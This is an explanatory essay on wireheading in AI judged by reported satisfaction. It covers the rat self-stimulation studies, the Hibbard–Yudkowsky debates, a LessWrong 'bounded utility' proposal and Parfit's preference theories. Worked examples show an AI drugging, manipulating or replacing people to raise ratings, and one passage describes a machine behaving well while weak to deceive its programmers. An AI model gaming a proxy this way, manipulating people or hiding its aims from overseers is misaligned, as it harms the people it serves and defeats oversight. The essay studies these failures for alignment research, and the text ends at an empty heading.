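# Wireheading when AI is judged by reported satisfaction, and how to guard against it

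## Wireheading, satisfaction and proxies

Wireheading means raising a measure of reward or satisfaction by acting on the brain, the mind or the measuring device rather than on what the measure stands for. The word goes back to animal experiments of the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence borrowed it to describe a similar problem. If someone tells a powerful machine to make people happy, electrodes or drugs may achieve that with less effort and more reliably than giving people good lives.

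The problem also arises in designs that sound far more sensible. Suppose an AI predicts several possible futures, predicts how the people in each would answer if asked how satisfied they were with their lives, and brings about the future with the best answers. The judge is the part of the system that scores the futures, and its evaluation test is the set of questions or measurements it applies to the predicted people. People on a permanent drip of a euphoric drug might give better answers than people living well, in which case the judge would rank the drugged future first.

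### The rats

In a passage on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds recalled that he and Peter Milner set out at McGill University to explore a midbrain region that controls sleep, not to find pleasure. Researchers at Yale had just found an area whose stimulation animals learned to avoid, and the McGill group wanted to know whether animals might seek stimulation of another area.

According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, a rat in an open field received a quarter of a second of current at the press of a hand-held button, and Olds noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Later tests used a Skinner chamber, where an animal can press a lever itself. Olds and Milner published the finding in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Some of Olds's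 rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a Macmillan textbook that draws on Olds's 1956 article.

In a popular version of the story, the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, repeats it, while The Next Web (2021) treats it as a rumour. The Next Web article also reports that neuroscientists have since suggested the current may have produced "wanting" without "liking", or craving without enjoyment. Five thousand presses an hour show that a rat will work for the current, but not that the rat enjoys it.

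### Whose head gets the wire

A machine could do something similar to what the rats did. A reinforcement learner is a program that learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard points to a close parallel to the rat experiment, the "delusion box" that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The box lets a learner raise the reward it observes without achieving anything, and they showed that reinforcement learners will choose to use it.

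Here, the AI wireheads people rather than itself. AISafety.info gives the stock example of an AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin. Stopping an AI from tampering with its own reward does not prevent this.

Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms and machines might not wirehead themselves, suggests that whether an agent does so depends largely on when it scores its plans. An agent that scores a plan after carrying it out can rewrite its scoring rule and give itself full marks. An agent that scores the plan beforehand, by its current goals, will refuse because fake marks leave those goals unmet. Tomasik calls the argument speculative. Even if it is right, an agent of the second kind would have no reason to refuse to drug people if its goal were for them to report high satisfaction, because the drugged people really would report it. From here on, "wireheading"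 without a qualifier means wireheading a person.

### One Saturday, measured four ways

Ruta, a fictional person, spends a wet Saturday patching her roof. She is cold, and she hates ladders. That evening her daughter phones to say she
 passed her nursing exam. Ruta then rates her satisfaction with her life as 8 on a survey app's scale from 0 to 10. Her daughter had actually failed the exam but could not bring herself to say so.

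Pleasure is how good an experience feels while it lasts. Ruta felt little of it on Saturday, perhaps a 3 on average. Reported satisfaction is the rating a person gives, or that someone predicts she would give, when asked about her life. Ruta's was 8, because in the evening she was thinking about how her house was dry and her daughter had qualified.

Preference satisfaction is the degree to which the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not she knows it. Ruta wanted a sound roof and has one, but she also wanted her daughter to pass, and her daughter didn't. On this measure, her day went worse than she believes. Tomasik uses the same gap between belief and reality to explain why people would decline the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In Tomasik's version, the machine makes its users believe that they, their families and the world are all perfectly happy, without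 changing their families' actual situation.

The word "utility" has several meanings. In decision theory, it is a number that a utility function assigns to an outcome. Hibbard (2014) states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed, and transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose Ruta would most like a Saturday with a patched roof and a real pass, then the Saturday she had, and last a Saturday in bed with films while the roof leaked and her daughter failed. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 record that order, so the Saturday in bed has the lowest utility even though it is the most pleasant.

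An AI can also have a utility function, but it need not match Ruta's, because the AI's designer decides what goes into it. Saturday is worth 8 to the AI if the designer uses the app's rating and 3 if the designer uses pleasure.

Now put a drug in Ruta's tea before the app asks its question. She taps 10. The roof is no drier and the daughter has still failed, but the AI that counts ratings has just had its best day. (Altering the app so that it records a 10 would work equally well, and would at least leave Ruta alone.)

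### Measuring a proxy and maximising it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the one that matters. Ruta's rating is a proxy for how her life is going. Proxies are common, and most are reliable. Tomasik treats the rewards that animals feel as proxies for evolutionary fitness. Sweetness, for example, was a good enough proxy for nourishment until people invented artificial sweetener.

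A proxy that is accurate on average is not enough once something starts choosing by it. Imagine 1,000 towns. In 995 of them, satisfaction ratings follow how well people live, and none of these towns averages above 8.5. In the other five, something in the water raises every rating to 10. A surveyor who only wants to describe the towns can tolerate this, because only five readings in a thousand are wrong. But an AI that picks the town with the highest rating will always pick one of those five.

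An AI could be given the same ratings and the task of finding the highest-rated town and remaking the others to match it. If it looks at ten towns at random, it has about a 5% chance of finding a drugged one and copying it. If it looks at a hundred, the chance is about 41%, and if it looks at all thousand, it is certain to copy a drugged town. The proxy and its average accuracy are the same in each case, but a more thorough search for the highest rating is more likely to end at a town whose rating is wrong. A powerful AI could also go beyond the existing towns and work out what drug to put in the water to raise the ratings.

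So a proxy can perform well for years and then fail badly, with no warning in its record. This point was central to a sometimes bad-tempered dispute that lasted for most of the 2000s.

### Smiles, mannequins and electrodes

In a computer graphics column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed keeping future machines safe by giving them values rather than Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought that laws were ambiguous and that a clever enough machine would find the loopholes. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values, which makes the design a clear precursor of the judge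 described above.

Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people, but he did not consider that the machine might drug them instead.

In May 2003, on the SL4 mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence challenged advocates of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) offered a draft rule that any learning machine above a certain computing power must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, as recognised by an algorithm that experts in human behaviour had trained. Yudkowsky answered the same day that a machine could satisfy this rule with "euphoride", evidently a bliss drug he made up, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He added that the machine would appear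 to work for as long as it lacked the power to do either.

Filling space with happy-looking mannequins and drugging the population are different failures. In the first case, the machine mistakes mannequins for happy people. In the second, it recognises people correctly, and the fault lies in how it makes them happy.

Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent mind predicts long-term effects, so it would learn that happiness goes with family, friends and meaningful work, and that misery goes with loneliness and addiction. He gave himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. His reply works against crude drugs, since a machine that foresees the misery of addiction will avoid causing it, but it fails for a drug with no comedown, which an accurate model of what makes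 people happy would rate highly. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her happiness, which is why he did not drug her.

The better-known round of the debate began in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In it, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because they made the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

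Yudkowsky (2006) argues convincingly in *Two draft papers* that a machine can easily tell two pictures apart by their pixels, but which one it classes as "happy" depends on the rule it has learned, and many rules fit the same training examples. He illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had really learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard had meanwhile given up hard-wiring the machine's idea of happiness and wanted people's agreement to keep correcting it. Yudkowsky thought this had the same problem, because the machine would make tiny speakers that played sounds of approval instead of tiny smiling faces.

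In *Magical Categories*, an essay now on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky assumed for the sake of argument that a machine could classify every human smile exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it became strong, it would wire real faces into permanent smiles. Of the two arguments, this one matters more for wireheading. Better recognition may well rule out the mannequins, but it would not rule out permanently stimulated people, because they are still human.

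In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell objected on the same list that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell told him to suppose that the machine permanently switched on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard said that nobody would recognise such a person as satisfied with life, and asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they plainly would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would pursue only what makes them happy. Hibbard countered that what people say is itself an expression of their emotions, which is true, but it is also true of people who have been drugged.

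Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes part of the difficulty as a programming problem. No computer language contains "happiness" as a basic term, so its definition must end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine meets its stated goal in a way its programmers didn't foresee. John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Told to make people smile, the machine paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres and runs them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom allows that the AI may understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but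 its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. This answers Hibbard's complaint about stupidity, because the machine in this version understands what the programmers meant.

Danaher notes Richard Loosemore's criticism that this picture assumes a style of AI nobody is obliged to build. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that because programmers cannot write out a complex goal in advance, a superintelligence would have to learn its goals, and that learning them involves reasoning about them, which allows ethics to influence them. These are fair points against a machine that blindly executes a three-word command. They help less with a judge whose score is simply a rating, because its designer has chosen to make the rating final. Hibbard came to take the danger seriously, and his 2014 book proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time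 from the perspective of people at another.

### Changing the answer

Ruta knows things about her life that no observer does, so a designer who stops asking her how she is must substitute someone else's opinion of how she ought to live. The question is whether a designer can learn from people's answers without rewarding the AI for changing them.

Good help also changes reported satisfaction. An AI can raise Ruta's rating by mending her roof or by drugging her tea. A designer therefore needs a way to separate changes in a person's circumstances from changes in the person. The natural comparison is with the do-nothing baseline, the predicted course of events if the AI takes no action. Influence is any change in someone's preferences, beliefs or feelings that would not have occurred on that baseline. By this definition, the drug's effect on Ruta is influence, but so are her relief at the mended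 roof and anything she learns from the AI, so forbidding all influence would forbid nearly all help.

The designer also has to choose whether to ask Ruta's present self, as she is when the AI decides, or her future self, as the AI predicts she will be after it acts. A drugged future self may approve of the drug wholeheartedly. The present self could have a veto, so that her rejection of a predicted future self blocks that future or cancels its score. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and if Ruta could veto every later version of herself, she might hold herself to her current opinions for life. This danger is called lock-in, and a rule strict enough to stop the AI from drugging her can easily cause it.

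## How a judge that asks future people for ratings comes to prefer wireheaded futures

Ruta's rating app is a toy, but a forum user once seriously proposed running a powerful AI on much the same principle. Dolores1984 posted *Brief Question about FAI approaches* on 19 September 2012 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an AI whose goals are safe for people.) The user asked why nobody simply designed an "average bounded utility maximizer", a judge that picks the future with the best average rating.

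Dolores had been reading Luke Muehlhauser's essay *So You Want to Save the World*, which argues that a good outcome from superintelligence depends on solving certain technical problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. One problem was to extract a clean utility function from human values. Dolores thought this was enormously difficult and perhaps impossible, and asking people how they were doing seemed much easier.

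### The design

Suppose the AI has to choose among several actions. It predicts the future each action would lead to and builds a model of every person in that future. At various times in the predicted future, it queries each model for the rating that person would give their satisfaction with life, on a scale with a fixed top and bottom. The AI averages the ratings over all people and times, then takes the action with the highest average.

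Write r(i, t, F) for the rating that person i gives at time t in future F. With n people and m times, the score of a future is

Score(F) = [sum of r(i, t, F) over every person i and every time t] ÷ (n × m)

and the AI brings about the future with the largest score. Dolores's own wording adds up each person's ratings over time before averaging across people. This gives the same ranking as long as every future covers the same stretch of time. If the stretches differ, the sum favours longer lives, so that ten years at 6 would beat seven years at 8.

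A commenter restated the design in nearly these terms, as choosing among futures using a test T that the judge applies to each predicted person. The commenter objected that the proposal puts the hard part of the problem in a black box and focuses on the machinery that uses the box. I think the formula supports this objection.

Apart from r, the formula uses only addition and division, so whether the AI does good or harm depends on what raises r.

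Dolores saw the black box as an advantage because the AI would only have to predict what people say, and nobody would have to work out a universal morality. The same commenter asked why the judge should ask questions at all when it could copy the mechanisms by which people evaluate futures and apply them directly. Dolores replied that a system such as a neural network can often predict behaviour without anyone being able to explain how, whereas asking a model a question is simple. There may also be a moral problem, raised in another objection in the thread. A model good enough to answer for Ruta may itself be a person, and the AI would have to model her in the bad futures as well as the good ones.

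Commenters also objected to the word "utility". In decision theory, the zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Ruta's numbers for her three Saturdays could be changed from 2, 1 and 0 to 200, 100 and 0 without changing her preferences. But if the AI averaged her numbers with a neighbour's, her influence on the result would depend on which version someone happened to write down. Dolores answered that "utility" was only shorthand and that the AI would use people's reports of how satisfied they were. Dolores conceded that people deceive themselves about their satisfaction, but thought the reports should be a reasonable approximation.

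Dolores expected a universe in which most people were happy with their lives and "nobody gets wireheaded". Her claim about wireheading depends on an extra rule that lets the present self veto predicted future selves, because without it the outcome would depend only on the ratings.

### Three lives and their averages

The AI would maximise the satisfaction that people can be expected to report, whatever they choose. Dolores made this point to correct a commenter who had described the design as asking what people would choose instead of what is best for them. If someone wanted to try heroin, the AI would step in, because it would expect the drug to reduce their long-term satisfaction drastically, outweighing any annoyance at the interference.

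Take three futures for Ruta, with ratings from 0 to 10 next year, in five years and in ten years.

| Ruta's future | Next year | In five years | In ten years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life that improves | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 |
| A drug that wears her down | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| A drug without decline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

Dolores is right about the drug that wears Ruta down. It scores 1.7 points below the ordinary life, and it would still score lower if Ruta resented the interference so much that next year's rating of the ordinary life dropped from 7 to 5, since 5, 8 and 8 average 7. The judge gets this result because it asks for ratings at several times. If it asked only about next year, it would compare a 10 with a 7 and choose the heroin. Hibbard's appeal to long-term life satisfaction was a similar approach, and it does deal with the crudest version of the problem.

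But the decline is the only thing the calculation counts against the drug. Without the decline, the drug would beat the ordinary life by more than two points. It would also win with a smaller decline. Ratings of 10, 8 and 6 average 8, so a drug that left Ruta steadily less satisfied, and worse off after ten years than she would have been without it, would still score higher than the ordinary life.

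Dolores's heroin example also depends on the AI overriding what Ruta wants. Ruta asks for heroin, and the AI refuses because her later ratings count for more than her present choice. The same reasoning applies when she refuses a drug. Suppose the AI forces her to take the no-decline drug, and she is so angry that she rates next year at 4 before the drug takes full effect. Her ratings of 4, 10 and 10 average 8, still above 7.7.

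Heroin isn't such a drug, and one may not exist yet, but the AI could search for one. The design requires it to predict what every person will say about their life years from now under each action open to it, and Dolores thought that anything unable to model people this well would hardly count as an AI. It could then test a million candidate drugs on its models of Ruta before giving one to the real Ruta, and look for ways to prevent tolerance and withdrawal. Dolores's reply assumes the AI is good enough at prediction to foresee heroin's harm but not good enough at pharmacology to remove it.

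The AI would look well behaved until it found such a drug. If it can choose only between the ordinary life and heroin, it picks the ordinary life every time. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine also behaved well while it was weak. A reader who commented on *Magical Categories*, the essay on Read the Sequences, argued that such a machine would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers, since the smiles it earned by pleasing them would be trivial beside those it could manufacture later.

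The bounded scale makes the difference between the two periods smaller, but an average over a long time can still reward such a plan. If people are wretched and give ratings of 0 for five years while the AI puts everything into developing the drug, then give ratings of 10 for the next 95 years, the average is 9.5. Ordinary life at a constant 8 would average 8 over the same hundred years.

### Changing the feeling, the standard or the reporter

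Several things can lead a person to rate their life a 10 without improving it, and they affect the person in different ways.

The AI can change the feeling. Ruta takes the drug, feels wonderful and says so. Her answer is honest and accurately describes her mood, so asking her more carefully or checking whether she is lying would not lower the score. Changing the feeling is also likely to take little work. If mending her roof takes twenty hours and adds one point, while fitting a drug pump takes two hours and adds three, the pump yields thirty times as many points per hour.

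The AI can instead change the standard Ruta uses to rate her life. She has to compare her life with something, perhaps her hopes, her neighbours' lives or her own past. An AI could make her forget what a dry house is like, or convince her that every roof in the country leaks. She would be as cold as before and might feel no different, but her rating might rise from 5 to 9 because she no longer believed that life could go better.

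A shift in standards can be good. A friend who persuades Ruta to stop comparing herself with film stars changes her standard too, and probably does her a favour. But after such a shift, an 8 next year and an 8 in ten years may not measure the same thing, and the formula adds them together as if they did.

Finally, the AI can change the reporter. In the mildest case, Ruta keeps her feelings and her standards but says "ten" by reflex whenever anyone asks about her life. One commenter on Dolores's post imagined a far more extreme future in which everyone is alive in a vegetative but well-protected state and responds to any stimulus by announcing a level of happiness that "saturates the safe upper bound". Another objection was that, without the veto, the AI would turn everyone into little cards that read "I am as happy as can be". The cards resemble Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-faces, with a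 written report in place of a facial expression.

The vegetative patient is a harder case for Dolores than the cards. A designer might exclude the cards by requiring that a living human answer the question, but the patient meets that requirement. He is the same organism as before, and he produces the right sentence when asked. Asking him cannot establish whether he feels anything.

Even when an ordinary drugged population already reports 10, an AI can raise the expected average by making those reports more reliable. Suppose that at any given time there is a one-in-fifty chance that Ruta's pump has failed and she gives a 5. Her expected rating is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5, or 9.9. A patient with no moods and very little to go wrong might have an expected rating of 9.99, and a printed card would have 10, if the judge accepts its answer. So an AI that maximises the expected average has a reason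 to remove whatever in a person might one day produce a different answer, which includes most of what we would call the person. The commenter's detail that the patients are "well-protected" fits this reasoning.

Replacing people altogether is another way to change the reporter. Dolores warned that if the judge simply counted the ratings of newly created people, the fastest way to a high score would be to kill the human race and build "resource-cheap barely-sapient happy monsters" in its place. Dolores therefore added a condition that any action must maximise both the utility of all foreseeable minds and that of all minds now alive.

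This condition may be impossible to satisfy. If one action gives the living an average of 9 and all minds an average of 8, and another gives them 8 and 9, neither action is best on both averages. The condition also doesn't protect Ruta if the AI turns her into a happy monster instead of replacing her with one, because the living and everyone else then average 10.

The judge needs a separate rule for deaths, because a dead person gives no rating. If the drug that wears Ruta down kills her before the ten-year question, and the judge averages only the answers it receives, her 10 and 6 average 8, and the fatal addiction scores higher than the ordinary life. Dolores proposed that the original model of the person, as she is now, should rate being dead. If Ruta rates it 0, the average falls to 5.3 and the ordinary life scores higher. This answers Hibbard's old worry about raising the average through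 deaths, except where people would rate death highly. Dolores accepted that exception and said that if someone wanted to commit suicide, dying would count in favour of the future. The rule doesn't affect the ratings of people who stay alive and say "ten".

### What the bounded scale prevents

The design's name includes "bounded" because the scale has a fixed top and bottom. These limits are meant to deal with what philosophers call a utility monster, a being that gets so much more satisfaction out of everything than anyone else that maximising total satisfaction would mean giving it everything.

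Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 999 people rate their lives at 8 and one person, on a scale with no top, answers "one million". The average is about 1,008. If everyone else's rating fell to 0 so that this person's could double, the average would rise to 2,000. Read the Sequences gives a more extreme example, in which Yudkowsky imagines a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex, a number with too many digits to write down. One such agent would outweigh every human who has ever lived.

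On a scale from 0 to 10, no one can claim more than a 10. In a population of 1,000, one person can move the average by at most a hundredth of a point. Dolores compared this to a vote in which everyone has an equal and finite share of the machine's utility to divide among possible futures. Dolores wrote that an unbounded scale would be a "nightmare scenario" and an incentive for abuse.

Equal votes prevent a minority from taking over the result, but they offer no protection when the AI can change how every voter votes. Wireheading doesn't require anyone to exceed their share, because the drugged Ruta and her neighbours each give a 10, which is a permitted answer.

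Treating Ruta's ratings as a vote divided among the three futures doesn't help either. If the AI rescales her averages to add up to 1, the ordinary life gets 0.32, the drug that wears her down 0.25 and the drug without decline 0.42 (the shares fall just short of 1 because of rounding). If it instead sets her worst future to 0 and her best to 1, the three futures get 0.42, 0 and 1. Any rescaling that keeps her scores in the same order leaves the drug without decline in first place.

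The commenters spent more time on whether a common scale is fair, and one of their examples has a consequence for wireheading that they did not discuss. Two people, A and B, have identical preferences, except that A also strongly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. Suppose everything in ordinary life is worth between 0 and 10 to each of them, and an odd number of stars would be worth another 90 to A. If the AI rescales each person's range to run from 0 to 1, A's ordinary life falls between 0 and 0.1, while B's covers the whole range. A dinner worth 5 to each of them counts as 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, so the AI gives every dinner to B. The commenter who devised the example first thought A would be the utility monster, but later agreed that it was B.

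Something similar can happen with ratings. Ruta's gloomy neighbour has never rated his life above 3 and keeps the top of the scale for things that will not happen. Kindness and good fortune might bring him to a 4. An AI gains seven points by wireheading him, but only three by wireheading someone already at 7. If it can wirehead only some of the population, it gains most by starting with the people who are hardest to please. One commenter suggested calibrating people's scales on a basket of familiar outcomes rather than on extremes. This would treat A and B alike over dinner and bring the neighbour's scale closer to everyone else's, but a drug could still push him to the top of it.

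A commenter in the thread asked whether the bound limited each person's utility or the total for a whole world, in which case all worlds above the limit would tie. Dolores confirmed that it applied to each person. A cap on the total could remove the AI's reason to prefer the drug, but it would not give the AI a reason to avoid it. With a cap of 7.5, Ruta's ordinary life and the drug without decline would both score 7.5, so any uncertainty would decide between them. If the ordinary life had a one-in-ten chance of going badly and averaging only 5, its expected capped score would be 7.25, while a dependable drug would still score 7.5.

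### Counting in standard deviations

When a commenter objected that asking people about their utility does not produce a utility function, Dolores offered a more exact question. People would say how satisfied they were in standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. If the mean rating is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, someone at 8 is one standard deviation above average and reports +1. In general, a person with rating r reports

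z = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Dolores did not specify whose average this should be, and the result depends on it.

Suppose each rating is standardized using the mean and standard deviation of the population in the predicted future. The standardized ratings, z, then average zero in any future where ratings vary at all. For example, if three people rate their lives at 2, 4 and 6 in one future and at 7, 8 and 9 in another, their z values are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both, so the judge gives the miserable future and the pleasant one the same score. If everyone's rating is 10, the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. This version removes the incentive to wirehead people only because it removes any incentive to improve their lives.

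The other natural choice is today's average, which stays fixed whatever the AI does. If today's mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, Ruta's ordinary life scores +0.8, the drug that wears her down scores 0, and the drug without decline scores +2. Subtracting one fixed number from every rating and dividing by another doesn't change their order, so wireheading still wins. A scale of standard deviations also has no natural top. Unless the designer adds one, a person could report being fifty standard deviations above today's average, which would bring back the utility monster problem.

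In practice, Ruta would have to compare her life with what she believes the average to be, so the AI could also change her standard by changing that belief. Suppose everyone in a population would rate their life at 6, but an AI persuades each of them that the average is 2. With a standard deviation of 2, they all report being two standard deviations above average. The judge records the same +2 as it does for the drug without decline, although nobody's life has changed and everyone is wrong about the others.

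## Satisfying preferences by changing them

Convincing people that the average life is a 2 raises their ratings but doesn't satisfy their preferences, because preference satisfaction depends on the world, not on what people believe about it. Falsely telling Ruta that her daughter passed the nursing exam might make her happy, but it wouldn't satisfy her wish for her daughter to pass. An AI that ranked futures by preference satisfaction would therefore have much less reason to deceive people, but it would still have a reason to change what they want.

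### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, supposed that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She wouldn't know she was in the tank (quoted in University of Notre Dame, *The Experience Machine*). Customers worried about missing something could draw on companies' research into many other people's lives. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life.

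Nozick thought we would refuse, and Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* gives two of his reasons. One is that people want to write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as if they had. The other is that they care about what sort of person they are, and someone floating in a tank is "an indeterminate blob".

A judge that relied on ratings would put Ruta in the tank, where she would dream of mending her roof and give a rating of ten. Her real roof would still be leaking, so a judge that compared the world with her preferences would not put her there.

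This protection depends on which preferences the judge counts. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguishes several preference-based theories of well-being. One of them, Preference-Hedonism, counts only preferences about the parts of a life that a person can detect by introspection. It can still favor a painful state over a pleasant one. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and on this theory his life went better for it. But if Ruta wants nobody to deceive her, the theory requires only that she believe nobody does. A designer who built it into the judge would therefore be back to putting her in the tank.

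The Success Theory, as Parfit calls it, counts all of a person's preferences about her own life, even when she cannot check whether they are satisfied. He imagines an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and never learns that his mistakes have wrecked his children's lives. On the Success Theory, this is bad for him, although he feels no different.

One could go further and count every preference a person has. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, wanting him to recover, and never hearing that he did. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery made his own life better, so he rejects this unrestricted theory. A judge has less reason to exclude such preferences, because it is choosing among futures for everyone, and the stranger's recovery is presumably worth having regardless of whose life it improves.

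Even the widest of these theories rules out putting Ruta in the tank only while she wants things that are outside it. If the AI first alters her so that she cares only about how her experiences feel, the tank satisfies every preference she has. The AI then doesn't need to hide the tank from her. It can tell her that the roof has fallen in, and she won't care.

Counting only the preferences of people who know all the facts does not help either. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, even though he knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics. Parfit uses the case to question whether informed preferences always match what is good for someone. An AI that maximises preference satisfaction would gain by turning ambitious mathematicians into people like this man, who needs only a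 lawn to satisfy his preference.

### Parfit's addictive drug

In Parfit's example of a manufactured preference, someone offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will have ample supplies, so that never happens. The injections and their after-effects feel neither good nor bad, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

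Whether this is a benefit depends on how a theory combines desires. The theories that Parfit calls Summative add up all of a person's desires, counting fulfilled ones as positive and unfulfilled ones as negative, with larger numbers for stronger desires. Parfit supposes that you would rather not become an addict and would always regret it. But these feelings might be fairly mild, since the only practical nuisance is remembering to carry the drug, whereas the cravings are extremely strong.

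Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Say that your wish not to become an addict costs 20 points on the day of the first injection, your regret costs 1 point every day, and each satisfied craving adds 5. After n days the drug has changed your total by

5n − n − 20 = 4n − 20

The total breaks even on the fifth day, and after a year it is 1,440 points ahead. An AI that used this sum would inject you, and it would have reason to look for a drug that produced a craving every hour.

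Parfit finds the conclusion implausible, and it is hard to disagree. The drug has only given you an extra desire that you always manage to satisfy. Judging by ratings would give no reason to provide the drug, because it doesn't make you feel better and the regret might lower your ratings slightly. In this case, adding up satisfied preferences does worse than asking people how they are.

An obvious repair is to ignore any desire that its owner would prefer not to have. This would exclude the addict's unwanted cravings, but Parfit objects that it would also exclude the desire to escape from pain. Someone in agony very strongly wants not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire, since without the dislike there would be no pain. The repaired theory would therefore imply that great pain could not be bad for anyone.

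### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit thinks it simpler to count only what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting an injection this morning is a local preference, while wanting not to be an addict is a global one. If only global preferences count, the drug makes your life worse, because you would prefer not to become addicted and would later prefer to be cured. The morning cravings don't count separately, since you already considered them in deciding what sort of life you wanted.

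Parfit gives a second case in which the two kinds of theory conflict. The choice is between fifty years of a superb life, full of love and achievement, and a life of indefinite length that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If a superb day is worth 100 points and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total once it has lasted more than 5,000 years. Parfit thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had, so a Global theory would also favor them. An AI that could extend lives and added up local desires would give him the drab life and make it last more than 5,000 years.

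So a judge that counted global preferences would refuse both the drug and the drab life. But Parfit's answer depends on assuming that the addict always regrets the addiction. An AI that can design the drug may also be able to remove the regret, with a second drug or patient persuasion. The addict would then want an injection each morning and also be glad, looking back over her whole life, that she lived this way.

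Before the injection she prefers a life without the drug, and afterwards she prefers a life with it. Parfit discusses a harmless version. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he does, he will never regret it. If only the preferences he has after choosing counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore also considers the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading gives him the better evening.

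Comparing the strength of a person's preferences is a poor way to restrain an AI that can change them, though it seems a sensible way to choose an evening when nobody is tampering with how glad the person will be. Someone who stays off the drug might be mildly glad of it, as most people are mildly glad not to be addicts when they think of it at all. The AI can make an addict ecstatic about being an addict. The comparison would then favour the drug, and by a wider margin the more the AI had altered her.

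One could stop consulting preferences. What Parfit calls an Objective List Theory holds that certain things are bad for people whether or not they want to avoid them, and his examples include being manipulated and deceived. This would count against what the AI did to the addict. But someone would have to write the list, and preference satisfaction was appealing partly because people's own preferences would determine what was good for them.

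### Sour grapes

People's wants also change without drugs or persuasion. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to what they can get, as in the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's taste changes without his noticing because the grapes are out of reach, whereas a monk might deliberately resolve to want less. Elster worried that people in bad circumstances may come to want very little, in which case satisfying their wants is weak evidence that their circumstances are good.

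Parfit's drug raises the sum by adding a desire and satisfying it. Adaptation also raises it, by removing an unsatisfied desire. Suppose Ruta's wish for a sound roof adds 5 points and her unmet wish for her daughter to qualify as a nurse takes away 5, so her total is 0. If she stops caring whether her daughter qualifies, it rises to 5. The AI could bring this about without touching her brain, by preventing the daughter from retaking the exam and waiting for Ruta to decide that nursing is a bad job anyway.

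Global preferences offer less protection here than against the addictive drug, because people who lower their hopes often lower them for their lives as a whole. Disregarding every preference that has adapted to circumstances would also be a mistake. For example, if a runner loses a leg and comes to love coaching, a judge that still scored her life by how much she ran would leave out something that now matters to her.

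### A model in which preferences can change

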